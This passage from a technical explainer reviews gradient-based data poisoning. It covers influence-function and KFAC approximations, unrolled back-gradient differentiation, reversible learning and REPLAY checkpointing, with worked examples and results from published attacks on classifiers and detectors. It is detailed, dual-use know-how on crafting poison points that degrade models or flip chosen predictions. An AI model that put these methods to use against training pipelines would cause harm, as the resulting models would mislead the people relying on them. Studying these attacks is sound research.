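For a strongly convex objective, only one set of parameters satisfies the stationarity condition, and any training method that works will find it. The attacker can therefore use the condition in place of the training procedure. For a network, the condition also holds at other minima, saddle points and maxima, and it does not determine which of these points the victim will reach. As *Natural Geometry of Robust Data Attribution* (2025) points out, a small change in the data can also lead training to a different minimum. A derivative taken at the old minimum cannot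 predict the move to a new one.

### Flat directions and negative curvature

In the two-parameter example, the Hessian is a 2 × 2 matrix of ones. It has no inverse because the loss has no curvature along the line of solutions. Differentiating the stationarity condition shows that the sensitivities of w₁ and w₂ must add up to 1, but doesn't determine either one. Gradient descent makes them equal, which the attacker can learn only from the training algorithm.

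Negative curvature is worse, because it can reverse the sign of the computed sensitivity. Suppose that near the current parameters the objective looks like −0.05w² − x_c w. Increasing x_c makes gradient descent push w up. But the Hessian is −0.1 and the mixed second derivative is −1, so the implicit formula gives a sensitivity of −10, which wrongly implies that w goes down. Conjugate gradients is also unreliable here, because the quadratic it is meant to minimise has no minimum.

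The usual fix is damping, which adds a positive number λ to each diagonal entry of H. In the two-parameter example, λ = 0.01 gives sensitivities of about 0.498 each, close to the true ½. In the example with negative curvature, λ has to exceed 0.1 to restore the right sign, and the result then depends heavily on λ. The sensitivity is 10 for λ = 0.2 and 100 for λ = 0.11.

Researchers often replace H with the Gauss–Newton matrix. This keeps the curvature of the loss as a function of the network's outputs and drops the part that comes from the curvature of those outputs as a function of the parameters. For common losses, the matrix has no negative curvature, so adding damping always makes it invertible. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) and *Steering by Influence* (2026) both use this substitute for language models because the original formula is undefined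 for networks whose Hessian is singular or has negative curvature. Being invertible does not guarantee that the substitute predicts what happens when a victim retrains.

### Poisoning only the last layer

Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, found a way to attack a deep network while keeping the inner problem convex. An influence function, a tool from robust statistics, gives the response of the trained parameters when one training example receives slightly more weight. If ℓ is the loss on that example and ε the extra weight, then

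∂ŵ/∂ε = −H⁻¹ · ∂ℓ/∂w

Differentiating this with respect to the example's pixels gives the effect of altering the example. Koh and Liang note that for continuous data the resulting attack is mathematically equivalent to the one Biggio and colleagues derived for support vector machines. But Koh and Liang used it for a different goal, which was to make the model misclassify a chosen test image by changing training images imperceptibly, without changing their labels.

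Koh and Liang attacked Inception v3, a large pretrained image classifier. They froze every layer except the last and trained that one to distinguish dogs from fish, using 900 images of each. The model classified 591 of 600 test images correctly. For each of these 591, the attack picked a training image, moved every pixel by a small fixed amount in the direction of the gradient's sign, and retrained the last layer. It repeated this 100 times.

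Changing one training image out of 1,800 flipped the prediction on 335 of the test images, or 57%. Changing two flipped 77%, and changing ten flipped all but one. In a separate test, the attacker targeted 30 photographs of one dog, and altering one training image flipped the predictions on 16 of them.

The difficulties above don't arise when only the last layer is trained, because this is logistic regression on the features that the frozen layers compute. The objective is convex, the Hessian covers one layer, and retraining to high precision is quick. The attacker still has to differentiate through the whole network to find how pixels affect the features, but this is ordinary backpropagation through a fixed function. The frozen layers also explain how such faint changes can have such a large effect. The altered images moved in pixel space by less than 1% of the typical distance between an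 image and the centre of its class, but they moved by about that whole distance in the features of the last frozen layer.

Koh and Liang demonstrated the attack only under narrow conditions. The victim has to keep the same frozen layers, as people often do when they adapt a published model. The training set was small, and they expected larger ones to be harder to attack. They also restricted each altered image to pixel values that round to the same 8-bit image as the original. Saving it as an ordinary 8-bit file would therefore erase the poison, so the attacker would need a way to deliver images at higher precision.

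### How reliable are influence estimates for whole networks?

Koh and Liang also tested influence functions on a 2,616-parameter network, training all its layers on a tenth of MNIST. After 500,000 iterations the network still had not converged, and its Hessian had negative curvature, so they added damping. They then removed the 100 most influential training images one at a time, training further from the existing parameters after each removal. The predicted and actual changes in a test image's loss had a correlation of 0.86, which is surprisingly high given how many assumptions the network violated.

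The calculation did not carry over well to larger networks. Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, ran similar tests on a range of architectures. The table gives their correlations for the test image with the highest loss. Weight decay is a penalty on large weights, and CIFAR-10 is a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes.

| Network | MNIST, with weight decay | MNIST, without | CIFAR-10, with weight decay |
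|---|---|---|---|
| Small network (2,600 parameters) | 0.95 | 0.41 | not tested |
| LeNet (44,000 parameters) | 0.83 | 0.18 | 0.81 |
| VGG13 | 0.34 | 0.38 | 0.67 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.49 | 0.14 | 0.64 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.24 | 0.08 | 0.46 |

For a typical test image, most of the correlations were lower still. Basu and colleagues tried two test images with ResNet-50 on ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million training photographs, and the correlations were below 0.15 for both. But the comparison itself was unreliable. When they trained the network for two more passes over all the data, the loss on one test image fell by 0.68 without any image having been removed. With that much noise, even a perfect estimate might give a low correlation. *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions* (Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2023) re-examined these experiments and considered whether the validation procedures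 were themselves a problem.

*If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (Bae, Ng and colleagues, 2022) splits the difference between an influence estimate and retraining from scratch into five parts. Three dominated on every task: starting from the trained parameters instead of random ones, damping, and incomplete training. The other two, the straight-line approximation and the inexact solution of the linear system, were at least ten times smaller for most networks. A better solver would therefore fix very little, which is strong evidence that the size of the Hessian was never the main obstacle.

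Bae and colleagues draw a more hopeful conclusion from the same result. Influence functions accurately estimate what would happen if training instead resumed from the current parameters, with one example reweighted and a penalty for moving far from the current parameters or predictions. They consider this useful for finding mislabelled data and even for poisoning. It seems less useful to an attacker whose victim trains from scratch, because that attacker needs to know about the models the victim might reach from a random start. It is more useful if the victim fine-tunes a model that the attacker also has.

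Influence functions have some theoretical support for deep networks, since Mlodozeniec and colleagues derive them without assuming convexity, as a limit of differentiating through the training steps. Retraining after each move can also make up for a crude estimate, as in Mei and Zhu's wine experiment, but for a large network each retraining is a full training run.

### A cheaper approximate inverse

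Liao and colleagues keep the implicit formula and replace the inverse Hessian with an approximation called KFAC, short for Kronecker-factored approximate curvature. It treats each layer of the network separately and ignores the curvature that links one layer to another. Within a layer, it starts from the Gauss–Newton matrix and splits it into two much smaller ones: A, which describes how the layer's inputs vary together, and B, which does the same for the gradients at its outputs. If V is the vector to be multiplied, arranged in the shape of the layer's weights, the approximate inverse acts on it as

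B⁻¹ V A⁻¹

A layer with 784 inputs and 100 outputs has 78,400 weights, and its full curvature matrix would have about 6 billion entries. A and B together have about 625,000. The split would be exact if the inputs and the output gradients varied independently, but in a trained network they generally do not. Each matrix also needs damping.

In the linear regression test, KFAC's error stayed at 0.76% for every model size, while conjugate gradients became less accurate as the model grew. That test was bound to favour KFAC, which is exact for linear regression. The poisoning experiment is more informative. Liao and colleagues took TGDA, an existing attack on neural networks, and swapped its Hessian calculation for KFAC. Poison made up 3% of the data, and they measured the damage after retraining the victim. Drops in accuracy are in percentage points:

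| Victim | Clean accuracy | Drop from label flips | Drop from TGDA with Hessian | Drop from TGDA with KFAC | Attack time, Hessian to KFAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, MNIST | 92.3% | 1.5 | 2.8 | 5.4 | 0.7 to 0.4 hours |
| Multilayer perceptron, MNIST | 98.0% | 0.05 | 1.5 | 4.0 | 7.3 to 3.2 hours |
| Convolutional network, CIFAR-10 | 64.3% | 0.2 | 2.0 | 3.4 | 21.5 to 6.2 hours |

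KFAC made the attack faster and stronger. The attack may be stronger because KFAC follows the true gradient more closely, or because it is more stable than an inexact solution with the real Hessian. The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations.

These models were very small by the standards of 2026. The convolutional network had two convolutional layers and one fully connected layer. Its clean accuracy was 64%, far below the 92% that a ResNet-18 reaches on CIFAR-10 elsewhere in the same paper. Logistic regression, the only convex model of the three, lost the most accuracy.

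Liao and colleagues did run KFAC on a much larger model, the 110-million-parameter language model BERT, but they used it defensively, to learn to give less weight to wrongly labelled training examples. On one dataset of questions, this raised accuracy from 60% to 78% when they trained only the last of BERT's twelve layers, and from 61% to 64% when they trained all twelve. They suggest that the gradient is more stable when fewer parameters are trained. The attack on Inception also benefited from being restricted to the last layer.

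On a larger attack, the implicit approach was slower and less effective than a simpler one. The attacker added faint noise to every training image so that models trained on the images would fail on clean ones. With KFAC, the attack took 3.8 hours and lowered a ResNet-18's accuracy from 92% to 42%. With conjugate gradients, it took 11.5 hours and lowered accuracy only to 78%. Error minimisation, which does not solve the bilevel problem, lowered accuracy to 33% in under half an hour.

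## How can an attacker differentiate through a whole training run?

Since the training of a deep network seldom reaches a minimum, the attacker can instead define the trained model as whatever comes out of T steps of gradient descent from a given starting point. The bilevel problem then becomes

maximise L(D_val, w_T) over the permitted values of x_c,

where w_(t+1) = w_t − η · ∂𝓛/∂w for t = 0, …, T − 1.

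The inner minimisation is now a long computation that uses x_c at every step, so the attacker can differentiate through it with the chain rule. This method is called unrolling. Domke (2012) developed it in *Generic Methods for Optimization-Based Modeling* for models that label images or remove noise from them, where the inner problem was to find the best output for given weights and the outer problem was to choose the weights. Domke fixed the number of steps in advance. A rule such as "stop when the gradient is small enough" can make the result non-differentiable, because a tiny change in the data may trigger one more step and make the result jump.

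### The backward pass

Let a_t be the gradient of the attacker's final loss L with respect to w_t, the parameters at step t. It measures how a small change to w_t would affect L after the remaining training steps. At the final step, a_T is ∂L/∂w at w_T, an ordinary gradient on the validation data.

A nudge to w_t affects w_(t+1) in two ways. It carries over directly, and it changes the gradient that the step subtracts. Together these give

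a_t = (I − ηH_t) · a_(t+1)

where H_t is the Hessian at w_t. The poison point also affects the gradient that each step subtracts, so each step makes its own contribution to the attacker's gradient:

−η · (∂²𝓛/∂w∂x_c)ᵀ · a_(t+1)

with the mixed second derivative again taken at w_t. The attacker starts with a total of zero and works back from the last step to the first, adding each step's contribution and then updating a. At the end, the total is ∂L/∂x_c. This is reverse-mode differentiation, the same procedure as the backpropagation that computes gradients inside a network, with training steps in place of layers.

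In the earlier one-parameter example, the training objective is ½(w − 1)² + ½(w − x_c)², the attacker's loss is ½(w − 1)², and x_c = 3. With w₀ = 0 and η = 0.1, each step replaces w by 0.8w + 0.4, and after five steps w is 1.345. The backward pass therefore starts from a₅ = 0.345. The Hessian is 2, so each step back multiplies a by 1 − 0.1 × 2 = 0.8. The mixed derivative is −1, so each step contributes 0.1 times the current a.

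| Training step | w before the step | a after the step | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5th | 1.181 | 0.345 | 0.0345 |
| 4th | 0.976 | 0.276 | 0.0276 |
| 3rd | 0.720 | 0.221 | 0.0221 |
| 2nd | 0.400 | 0.176 | 0.0176 |
| 1st | 0 | 0.141 | 0.0141 |

The contributions add up to 0.116. Retraining for five steps with x_c = 3.1 raises the loss by 0.0122, close to the 0.0116 that this gradient predicts.

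The attacker again needs only matrix-vector products, so the backward pass takes a small multiple of the training run's time, regardless of the number of pixels. A single pass gives the gradient for every poison point in the training set. The alternative, forward mode, updates the sensitivity ∂w_t/∂x_c alongside training and needs no backward pass, but it carries a full matrix from step to step. Shaban, Cheng and colleagues (2018), in *Truncated Back-propagation for Bilevel Optimization*, put its running time at N times that of reverse mode, where N is the number of quantities to optimise (784 for one MNIST image).

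### Why it needs no inverse and no convexity

Suppose that the run is long and settles at a minimum, so that H barely changes over the later steps. The contributions then contain the sum

η · (I + (I − ηH) + (I − ηH)² + …)

which is a geometric series for H⁻¹. In the example it is 0.1 × (1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + …) = 0.5, the inverse of the Hessian 2. Shaban and colleagues prove the general version, in which the backward pass builds up the inverse Hessian one term at a time and converges to the implicit formula.

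A run that stops early produces only the first terms of the series, which are the correct terms for the model the victim ends up with. In the earlier direction with curvature 0.001, the backward pass gives the actual response of about 95, whereas the implicit formula gives 1,000.

The training objective need not be convex, because the derivation doesn't rely on a minimum. For the earlier objective −0.05w² − x_c w, where the implicit formula gave the wrong sign, each step back with η = 0.1 multiplies a by 1.01. After ten steps, the backward pass gives the correct sensitivity, about +1.05. In the model that depends only on the sum of its two parameters, the backward pass gives each parameter a sensitivity approaching ½, without damping. According to Muñoz-González and colleagues, the only requirement is that the learning algorithm update its parameters smoothly.

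Domke's experiments suggest that these advantages matter in practice. On image denoising, unrolled training with ten inner steps fitted a model with 24 filters in about 33 hours. Implicit differentiation with conjugate gradients could fit only 14 filters in the time available, and its training error sometimes rose after a filter was added. Domke attributes these increases to solving the inner problems too imprecisely.

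The derivative is exact only for the run that the attacker simulates, with its particular starting point, order of examples, learning rate and number of steps. If the victim's run differs, the attacker can only hope that the poison transfers. In *Gradient-based Hyperparameter Optimization through Reversible Learning*, Maclaurin, Duvenaud and Adams (2015) used this kind of gradient to tune learning rates, drawing a new random seed for each evaluation so that the result would not depend on one starting point. An attacker could partly remedy the problem by doing the same when optimizing poison points.

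### How long must the simulated run be?

Attackers have a strong incentive to simulate short runs, because every change to the poison requires a new one. In the one-parameter example, the sensitivity of w_T to x_c is 0.5(1 − 0.8^T), and the length of the run changes more than the size of the gradient:

| Steps T | w_T | Sensitivity to x_c | Slope of attacker's loss | Attacker's gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
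| 1 | 0.40 | 0.10 | −0.60 | −0.06 |
| 5 | 1.34 | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.12 |
| 20 | 1.98 | 0.49 | 0.98 | 0.48 |
| No limit | 2 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.50 |

After one step the parameter is still below its clean value of 1. Raising x_c would bring the parameter closer to 1 and lower the loss, so the gradient is negative. That sign is correct for a victim who stops after one step but wrong for one who keeps training, and the attacker would then move the poison point in the direction that helps the victim. In this example the sign is correct from the fourth step on.

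In their attack, Muñoz-González and colleagues replace full training with a short run of 60 to 200 steps, depending on the model. They chose these numbers to get stable gradients.

Early in training, a weight's sensitivity to a training input can have the wrong sign. Suppose a model with one weight predicts w · x_c, and its only training example has x_c = 1 and a target of 1. With squared error, training converges to w = 1/x_c, whose sensitivity to x_c is −1. But raising x_c also makes the first gradients larger, so w initially rises faster. Starting from w = 0 with a learning rate of 0.1, five steps take w 41% of the way to its final value, while its sensitivity goes from 0 to +0.25, further from −1 than at the start. The sensitivity first becomes negative at step 13.

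*The Curse of Unrolling* (Scieur, Gidel and colleagues, 2022) analysed this effect for quadratic objectives. With the learning rate that makes training converge fastest, the error in the derivative can grow for a number of steps proportional to the condition number, which is the ratio of the largest curvature to the smallest. A smaller learning rate can avoid this growth but slows convergence. The error matters for an attacker who uses a short run to approximate a long one. An attacker who simulates the victim's training exactly is unaffected, because the derivative is correct for that run even if it is far from the derivative at the minimum.

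### Differentiating through only the last steps

The attacker can also train for all T steps but backpropagate through only the last K. In the one-parameter example with T = 20 and K = 5, this gives a gradient of 0.33 instead of 0.48. The sign is right because the backward pass starts from the loss of a nearly trained model. Training for only five steps gave 0.12, so for a backward pass of the same length, it is better to shorten the differentiation than the training.

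*Understanding the Curse of Unrolling* (Mehmood, Knoll and Ochs, 2026) shows that leaving out the early steps can also reduce the curse. In the model that predicts w · x_c, the steps that start with w below 0.5 all come first, and each contributes with the wrong sign for an attacker who wants the derivative at the minimum. The paper also finds that starting each new run from the previous solution has a similar effect. This suits an attacker who moves the poison point a little at a time, but such a run no longer resembles a victim's training from scratch.

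Shaban and colleagues prove that if the training objective is strongly convex, the gradient error from backpropagating through only the last K training steps shrinks exponentially with K. It is at most proportional to (1 − ηα)^K, where η is the learning rate and α is the smallest curvature. In their experiments, a few steps often did about as well as the full backward pass, with half the computation time and much less memory. They also compare this truncated pass with K iterations of conjugate gradients. With a condition number of 100 and K = 50, the error bound shrinks to about 60% of its initial size for the truncated pass and 0.5% for conjugate gradients. Conjugate gradients is therefore better if the attacker has the exact minimum, but its guarantee doesn't hold otherwise.

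Deep networks don't satisfy the assumption of strong convexity. If it holds only near the end of training, the bound grows by a factor of 2^(T−K+1), which exceeds 10^30 when the attacker skips 100 steps. This is a worst case, but even in convex models, truncation can give flat directions too little weight. If a direction has curvature 0.001 and its real response after 1,000 steps is 95, the last 100 steps account for only 10 of that, so the truncated pass underestimates the response by a factor of about ten.

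Recent evidence from large models also supports using long backward passes. Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026), in *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, used metagradients to weight the training examples of reward models, which learn to score chatbot answers from people's preferences. They divided each run into at most 20 segments and differentiated through one segment at a time. Shortening the segments to a few steps significantly harmed performance, which they suggest may explain some earlier failures of the approach. They aimed to improve the model, but an attacker's derivative has the same form.

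### Storing the whole run

Each backward step uses the Hessian and the mixed derivative at w_t, so it requires w_t itself. Training normally overwrites old parameters, so the obvious solution is to save the parameters from every step.

One set of parameters for the network that Muñoz-González and colleagues attacked takes 1.8 megabytes, so saving them at every step takes 360 megabytes for 200 steps and 18 gigabytes for 10,000. Storage quickly becomes unmanageable for larger models. At four bytes per parameter, a model with 2 billion parameters takes 8 gigabytes. Adam, a common variant of gradient descent, also keeps two running averages per parameter, so each saved state takes 24 gigabytes and a thousand steps take 24 terabytes.

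These figures assume that the attacker saves only the state between steps and recomputes everything inside a step when needed. If the attacker instead applies automatic differentiation to the entire run as one computation, the intermediate results of every operation are saved. According to Engstrom and colleagues, that would take terabytes even for a toy model on MNIST.

Domke's algorithms used saved states, which was no great burden for runs of up to 15 steps.

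### Running training backwards

Maclaurin and colleagues wanted to avoid storing the run by retracing it from the end. They used gradient descent with momentum, in which the parameters have a velocity v that accumulates past gradients:

v_(t+1) = γ · v_t − (1 − γ) · ∂𝓛/∂w(w_t)

w_(t+1) = w_t + η · v_(t+1)

The number γ, often 0.9, sets how much of the old velocity survives each step. At the end of a step, the attacker has both w_(t+1) and v_(t+1), and can undo the step in reverse order:

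w_t = w_(t+1) − η · v_(t+1)

v_t = (v_(t+1) + (1 − γ) · ∂𝓛/∂w(w_t)) / γ

This works because the first line recovers the old parameters from known quantities alone. The attacker can then compute the gradient at those parameters and use it to recover the old velocity. In the one-parameter example with γ = 0.9 and η = 0.1, the first step from rest gives v₁ = 0.4 and w₁ = 0.04. Reversing the step gives w₀ = 0.04 − 0.1 × 0.4 = 0. The gradient there is −4, so v₀ = (0.4 − 0.4)/0.9 = 0. Both values match the starting point exactly.

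Reversing training this way fails on a real computer because rounding errors grow. Each backward step divides the velocity by γ, which also divides any rounding error in it by γ. With γ = 0.9, an error grows about 38,000-fold over 100 steps and more than 10^45-fold over 1,000. Maclaurin and colleagues report that the reversed run ends far from where training began and usually overflows.

They trace the problem to the purpose of training, which is to bring different starting points to the same good solution. In exact arithmetic, information about the starting point is preserved in ever smaller decimal places, but a computer rounds those away.

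To fix this, they saved only the information that rounding would destroy. They stored parameters and velocities as whole numbers with an implied decimal point, and wrote γ as a fraction such as 9/10. To multiply 57 by 9/10, the computer divides 57 by 10 to get 5 with a remainder of 7, then multiplies 5 by 9 to get 45. If it keeps the 7, it can later divide 45 by 9, multiply by 10 and add 7 to recover 57. They also stored part of the saved remainders in the velocity itself, which works because adding any number from 0 to 8 to 45 still gives 5 after whole-number division by 9. This leaves an average of about 0.15 bits to store per number at each step, roughly 200 times less than a new 32-bit number.

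With this method, Maclaurin and colleagues could differentiate with respect to the training data. They started from ten blank images, labelled 0 to 9, and adjusted every pixel to improve a model's performance on 10,000 validation digits. Adjusting the pixels to worsen performance instead would be an indiscriminate poisoning attack. However, the runs were short, lasting 100 steps each in their experiment on learning rates. The method also needs whole-number arithmetic, which Engstrom and colleagues say current large-scale training does not support.

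### Is plain gradient descent reversible?

The 2017 attack used gradient descent without momentum. Muñoz-González and colleagues claim that one can trace such training back exactly if the step size is fixed, but Engstrom and colleagues state that plain gradient descent is not reversible, even without rounding error. Muñoz-González and colleagues credit the idea of reversing the steps to Domke and to Maclaurin and colleagues, although Domke's algorithms did not reverse them.

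The difficulty is that undoing a step requires the gradient at the old parameters, which the attacker does not yet have:

w_t = w_(t+1) + η · ∂𝓛/∂w(w_t)

The rule printed in the 2017 paper uses the gradient at the new parameters instead. In the one-parameter example, the first step goes from 0 to 0.4. The gradient at 0.4 is −3.2, so reversing the step with this rule gives 0.4 − 0.32 = 0.08 instead of 0. After twenty steps forward and twenty back, the parameter is at 1.12 instead of 0. The paper's algorithm also evaluates both second derivatives at the parameters after each step, but the exact calculation uses the parameters before the step.

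In this example, neither slip affects the attacker's gradient, because the second derivatives are the same everywhere. In a network, the second derivatives vary with the parameters, and how much the slips matter depends on the learning rate and the curvature. If their product is 0.01, going back 200 steps on a quadratic objective recovers a starting point 2% too close to the minimum. The printed rule therefore doesn't reverse training exactly, but it is a reasonable approximation for short runs with small steps, and it may have been good enough for the attacks in that paper.

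Engstrom and colleagues' denial is mathematically a little too strong. If the learning rate times the largest curvature is below 1, only one w_t can lead to a given w_(t+1), and the attacker can find it by repeatedly putting the latest answer back into the right-hand side of the equation. In the example this gives 0.08, 0.016 and 0.0032, approaching the correct 0. Each repetition takes another gradient computation, and the result is still subject to rounding error. After about 75 training steps, w is indistinguishable from its limit of 2 in standard 32-bit precision, so the start can't be recovered. *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) states that avoiding storage requires each step to have an easily accessible inverse. Plain gradient descent steps can have an inverse, but it isn't easily accessible.

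### Saving some states and recomputing the rest

If training is deterministic, the attacker can recover any past state by rerunning training from an earlier saved one. This uses less memory but more computation than saving every state, and it works with any optimiser because it only runs training forwards. A simple version saves every √T-th state, where T is the number of training steps, and recomputes the states in between as the backward pass reaches them. Shaban and colleagues estimate that this stores about √T states and takes twice as much computation time as saving every state.

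Computer scientists call this checkpointing. Domke noted in 2012 that the storage needed for a more elaborate version grows only logarithmically with the length of the run. Maclaurin and colleagues nevertheless thought checkpointing would take too much memory for large networks trained for thousands of steps. Engstrom and colleagues showed otherwise with an algorithm called REPLAY.

REPLAY divides the run into k segments, divides each of those into k smaller ones, and continues until each segment is k steps long. With 4,096 steps and k = 16, it works as follows:

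1. Train once and save the state at the start of each 256-step segment.
2. Restart from the last of these states, at step 3,840, and save every 16th state.
3. Restart from step 4,080 and save every state.
4. Differentiate back through those 16 steps, delete their states, and restart from step 4,064.

The algorithm repeats this until it reaches step 0, and replaces the saved states of each larger segment when it has finished with them. At any time it holds at most about k states for each level of subdivision, and there are log_k T levels. Each level requires one more pass through training. The totals are k log_k T states and 1 + log_k T training runs. For 4,096 steps and states of 24 gigabytes:

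| Method | Saved states | Storage | Training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Save every state | 4,096 | 98 terabytes | 1 |
| REPLAY, k = 16 | 48 | 1.2 terabytes | 4 |
| REPLAY, k = 8 | 32 | 0.8 terabytes | 5 |
| REPLAY, k = 4 | 24 | 0.6 terabytes | 7 |
| REPLAY, k = 2 | 24 | 0.6 terabytes | 13 |

Small values of k make little sense here, since k = 2 saves no memory over k = 4 and takes almost twice as many runs. The backward pass itself adds a small multiple of the time of one run, as in every method.

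The recomputed states must match the originals, so the attacker has to fix the order of the data, any random changes to the images and every other source of randomness. The attacker can do this easily on their own computer, but the resulting gradient applies only to that one simulated run. Researchers now also use the algorithm for purposes other than poisoning. *GUILD* (2026), for example, applies it to measure how each recorded demonstration affects a policy trained to imitate the demonstrations.

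An exact gradient can be useless to an attacker. Each step back multiplies a by I − ηH, and the product grows exponentially where the curvature is negative or so steep that ηH exceeds 2. In the example with negative curvature, the multiplier is only 1.01, but after 1,000 steps the sensitivity of w to x_c reaches about 210,000. When Engstrom and colleagues applied REPLAY to standard training routines, the metagradients were often infinite, and they had to redesign the training before they could use metagradients for an attack.

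## What did the first back-gradient attacks achieve?

In 2017, Muñoz-González and colleagues ran their attack against spam filters, ransomware detectors and digit classifiers. Nearly all the models were small, and the attack damaged these badly. It had almost no effect on the one deep network they tried, and they suggested that deep networks may be more resilient to poisoning. Later experiments give several reasons to doubt this.

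### Spam and ransomware detection

The spam data came from Spambase, which contains 4,601 emails, 1,813 of them spam. Each email had 54 yes-or-no features, each recording whether a particular word occurs in it. The ransomware data covered 530 programs that encrypt a user's files and demand payment, and 549 harmless programs. Each program had 400 yes-or-no features recording what it did when it ran, such as changing particular files.

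Muñoz-González and colleagues attacked three models on each dataset: logistic regression, Adaline (another linear classifier, trained with squared error), and a neural network with one hidden layer of 10 units. Each model had 100 training examples, and the attacker had 400 validation examples and full knowledge of the victim. The attacker added up to 20 poison points and simulated 200 training steps for the network, 100 for logistic regression, and 80 for Adaline. They averaged the results over 10 random splits of the data.

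On spam, with 15% of the small training set poisoned (about 18 emails), the error reached about 30% for the two linear models and 25% for the network. On ransomware, the network seemed as vulnerable as the linear models.

The researchers also tested whether poison made for one model harms another, which they believed nobody had done before. Poison made for one linear model did about as much damage to the other linear model, and less but still noticeable damage to the network. Poison made for the network had much less effect on the linear models.

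### Ten digits

The next target was a logistic regression classifier for all ten MNIST digits, with 7,850 parameters and 1,000 training images. The attacker simulated only 60 training steps. With 60 poison points, just under 6% of the training set, the classification error almost doubled. The same number of random label flips raised the error much less. The error rose by similar amounts for most digits, although some, such as 5, were easier to poison.

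The error-specific attack aimed to make the classifier label 8s as 3s. With 40 poison points, just under 4% of the training set, the error on 8s rose from about 20% to 50%, mostly because the classifier labelled them as 3s. The error on 3s also rose slightly as a side effect. The poison points started as 3s and 8s with their labels swapped, which probably makes the two digits harder to separate even before any optimisation, so the gradient may not account for the whole increase.

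### A convolutional network

The last experiment was the first attempt to poison a deep network through all its layers. In their attack on Inception the same year, Koh and Liang had frozen every layer but the last. Muñoz-González and colleagues trained a convolutional network with more than 450,000 parameters on 1,000 images of the digits 1, 5 and 6. They added 10 poison points, or 1% of the training set, and repeated the experiment on five random splits. They optimised the poison points one at a time and went through all 10 twice. They also searched for a good step length at each move so that they could retrain the network less often.

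The attack raised the network's error slightly, but not significantly. Random label flips had no substantial effect either. Under the same conditions, the attack raised the error of logistic regression from 2% to 4.3%, while label flips raised it only to 2.1%.

The poison didn't transfer between these two models. Images made for logistic regression had no effect on the network, and images made for the network harmed logistic regression about as much as random label flips did.

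The images made for logistic regression had visible changes, but those made for the network looked identical to the digits they started from. Muñoz-González and colleagues compare this to evasion attacks, where imperceptible changes are enough to fool a deep network. But the changes to the poison images achieved very little. Another possible explanation is that the gradient was too small or too inaccurate to move the images far from their starting points. An image that hardly changes is little more than a digit with a flipped label, which would also explain why the images made for the network affected logistic regression the way label flips did.

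### Are deep networks more resilient?

Muñoz-González and colleagues wrote that deep networks seem more resilient "at least in this simple case" and against a very small share of poison, and they named the lack of a thorough evaluation as the main limitation of their work. They also concluded that an attacker who controls a small fraction of the data can significantly compromise neural networks, but their only evidence for this is the network with 10 hidden units. Later papers often describe the result more bluntly. For example, *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping* (2020) calls the 2017 attacks on neural networks ineffective because accuracy fell by less than 1%. That is fair for the convolutional network but not for the small one, which misclassified a quarter of the emails.

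The shortage of poison points cannot be the whole explanation, because 10 points were enough to double the error of logistic regression, though a network might need more. In *Defending Against Adversarial Denial-of-Service Data Poisoning Attacks*, Müller, Roschmann and Böttinger (2021) repeated the attack with 10% poison on a convolutional network trained on 300 images of the same three digits. The poisoned network reached 86% accuracy. Filtering out suspicious training images and retraining the network raised accuracy to 95%, so the poison had probably lowered it by at least nine percentage points.

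Müller and colleagues nevertheless say that their results confirm the greater resilience of convolutional networks, but the evidence is mixed. On the digits 1, 5 and 6, the convolutional network did slightly worse under attack than a small network with 10 hidden units, which reached 88%. On the other three image datasets it did better, by 2 to 9 percentage points. It is also unclear how much the gradient contributed. On three of the four image datasets, random label flips lowered the small network's accuracy exactly as much as the optimised poison did, although the optimised poison generally raised the loss more. Müller and colleagues report no label flips against the convolutional network.

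### The attack on the full dataset

The 2017 experiments used small training sets, which should have helped the attacker. Lu, Kamath and Yu (2022), in *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, found that the back-gradient attack and Biggio and colleagues' attack on support vector machines both become weaker as the training set grows, even if the share of poison stays at 3%. They then ran the back-gradient attack on the whole of MNIST and compared it with TGDA, the attack that Liao and colleagues later sped up. The table shows the drops in accuracy, in percentage points, and the time each attack took:

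| Victim | Clean accuracy | Label flips | Back-gradient attack | TGDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 92.35% | 1.52 | 2.53 (27 hours) | 2.79 (1.1 hours) |
| Three-layer network | 98.04% | 0.05 | 0.37 (239 hours) | 1.50 (15 hours) |
| Convolutional network | 99.13% | 0.01 | 0.09 (2,153 hours) | 1.11 (75 hours) |

Much of the convolutional network's apparent resilience came from the weakness of the back-gradient attack. That attack took about 90 days and barely affected the network, even with more than a thousand poison points. TGDA did about 12 times as much damage to the same network with the same share of poison points.

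One likely weakness of the back-gradient attack is that it optimises its points one at a time. It holds the others fixed while it adjusts each point, and its running time grows with the number of points. TGDA instead trains a network that alters a whole batch of images, so it can optimise the poison points jointly. But TGDA also computes its gradient with the implicit formula, keeps the images' original labels, and updates the victim alongside the poison, so the comparison doesn't show which difference mattered most.

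Lu and colleagues conclude that neural networks are generally still more robust than logistic regression because they lose fewer percentage points of accuracy. But the networks also make far fewer errors to begin with, so their relative increase in error can be larger. Under TGDA, the error of logistic regression rose from 7.7% to 10.4%, an increase of about a third, while that of the convolutional network more than doubled, from 0.9% to 2.0%. Under the back-gradient attack, the networks' error rose less in both absolute and relative terms.

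Lu and colleagues also tested how TGDA's poison transfers, again on MNIST. The table gives the accuracy drop in percentage points:

| Surrogate model | Logistic regression as victim | Three-layer network as victim | Convolutional network as victim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 2.79 | 0.12 | 0.27 |
| Three-layer network | 0.13 | 1.50 | 0.62 |
| Convolutional network | 3.22 | 1.47 | 1.11 |

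As in 2017, poison made for logistic regression did little to a convolutional network. But poison made for the convolutional network damaged logistic regression more than poison made for logistic regression did. The 2017 failure to transfer from the network to logistic regression was therefore probably not a general property of networks and linear models, since that poison had not worked on the network it was made for either.

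The choice of dataset may matter too. On CIFAR-10, TGDA with 3% poison lowered a ResNet-18's accuracy from 95% to 89%, a larger drop than it caused in any of the models on MNIST. Lu and colleagues suggest that MNIST may be harder to poison. If so, an experiment on three of its digits is weak evidence about deep networks in general.

### Was the simulated training too short?

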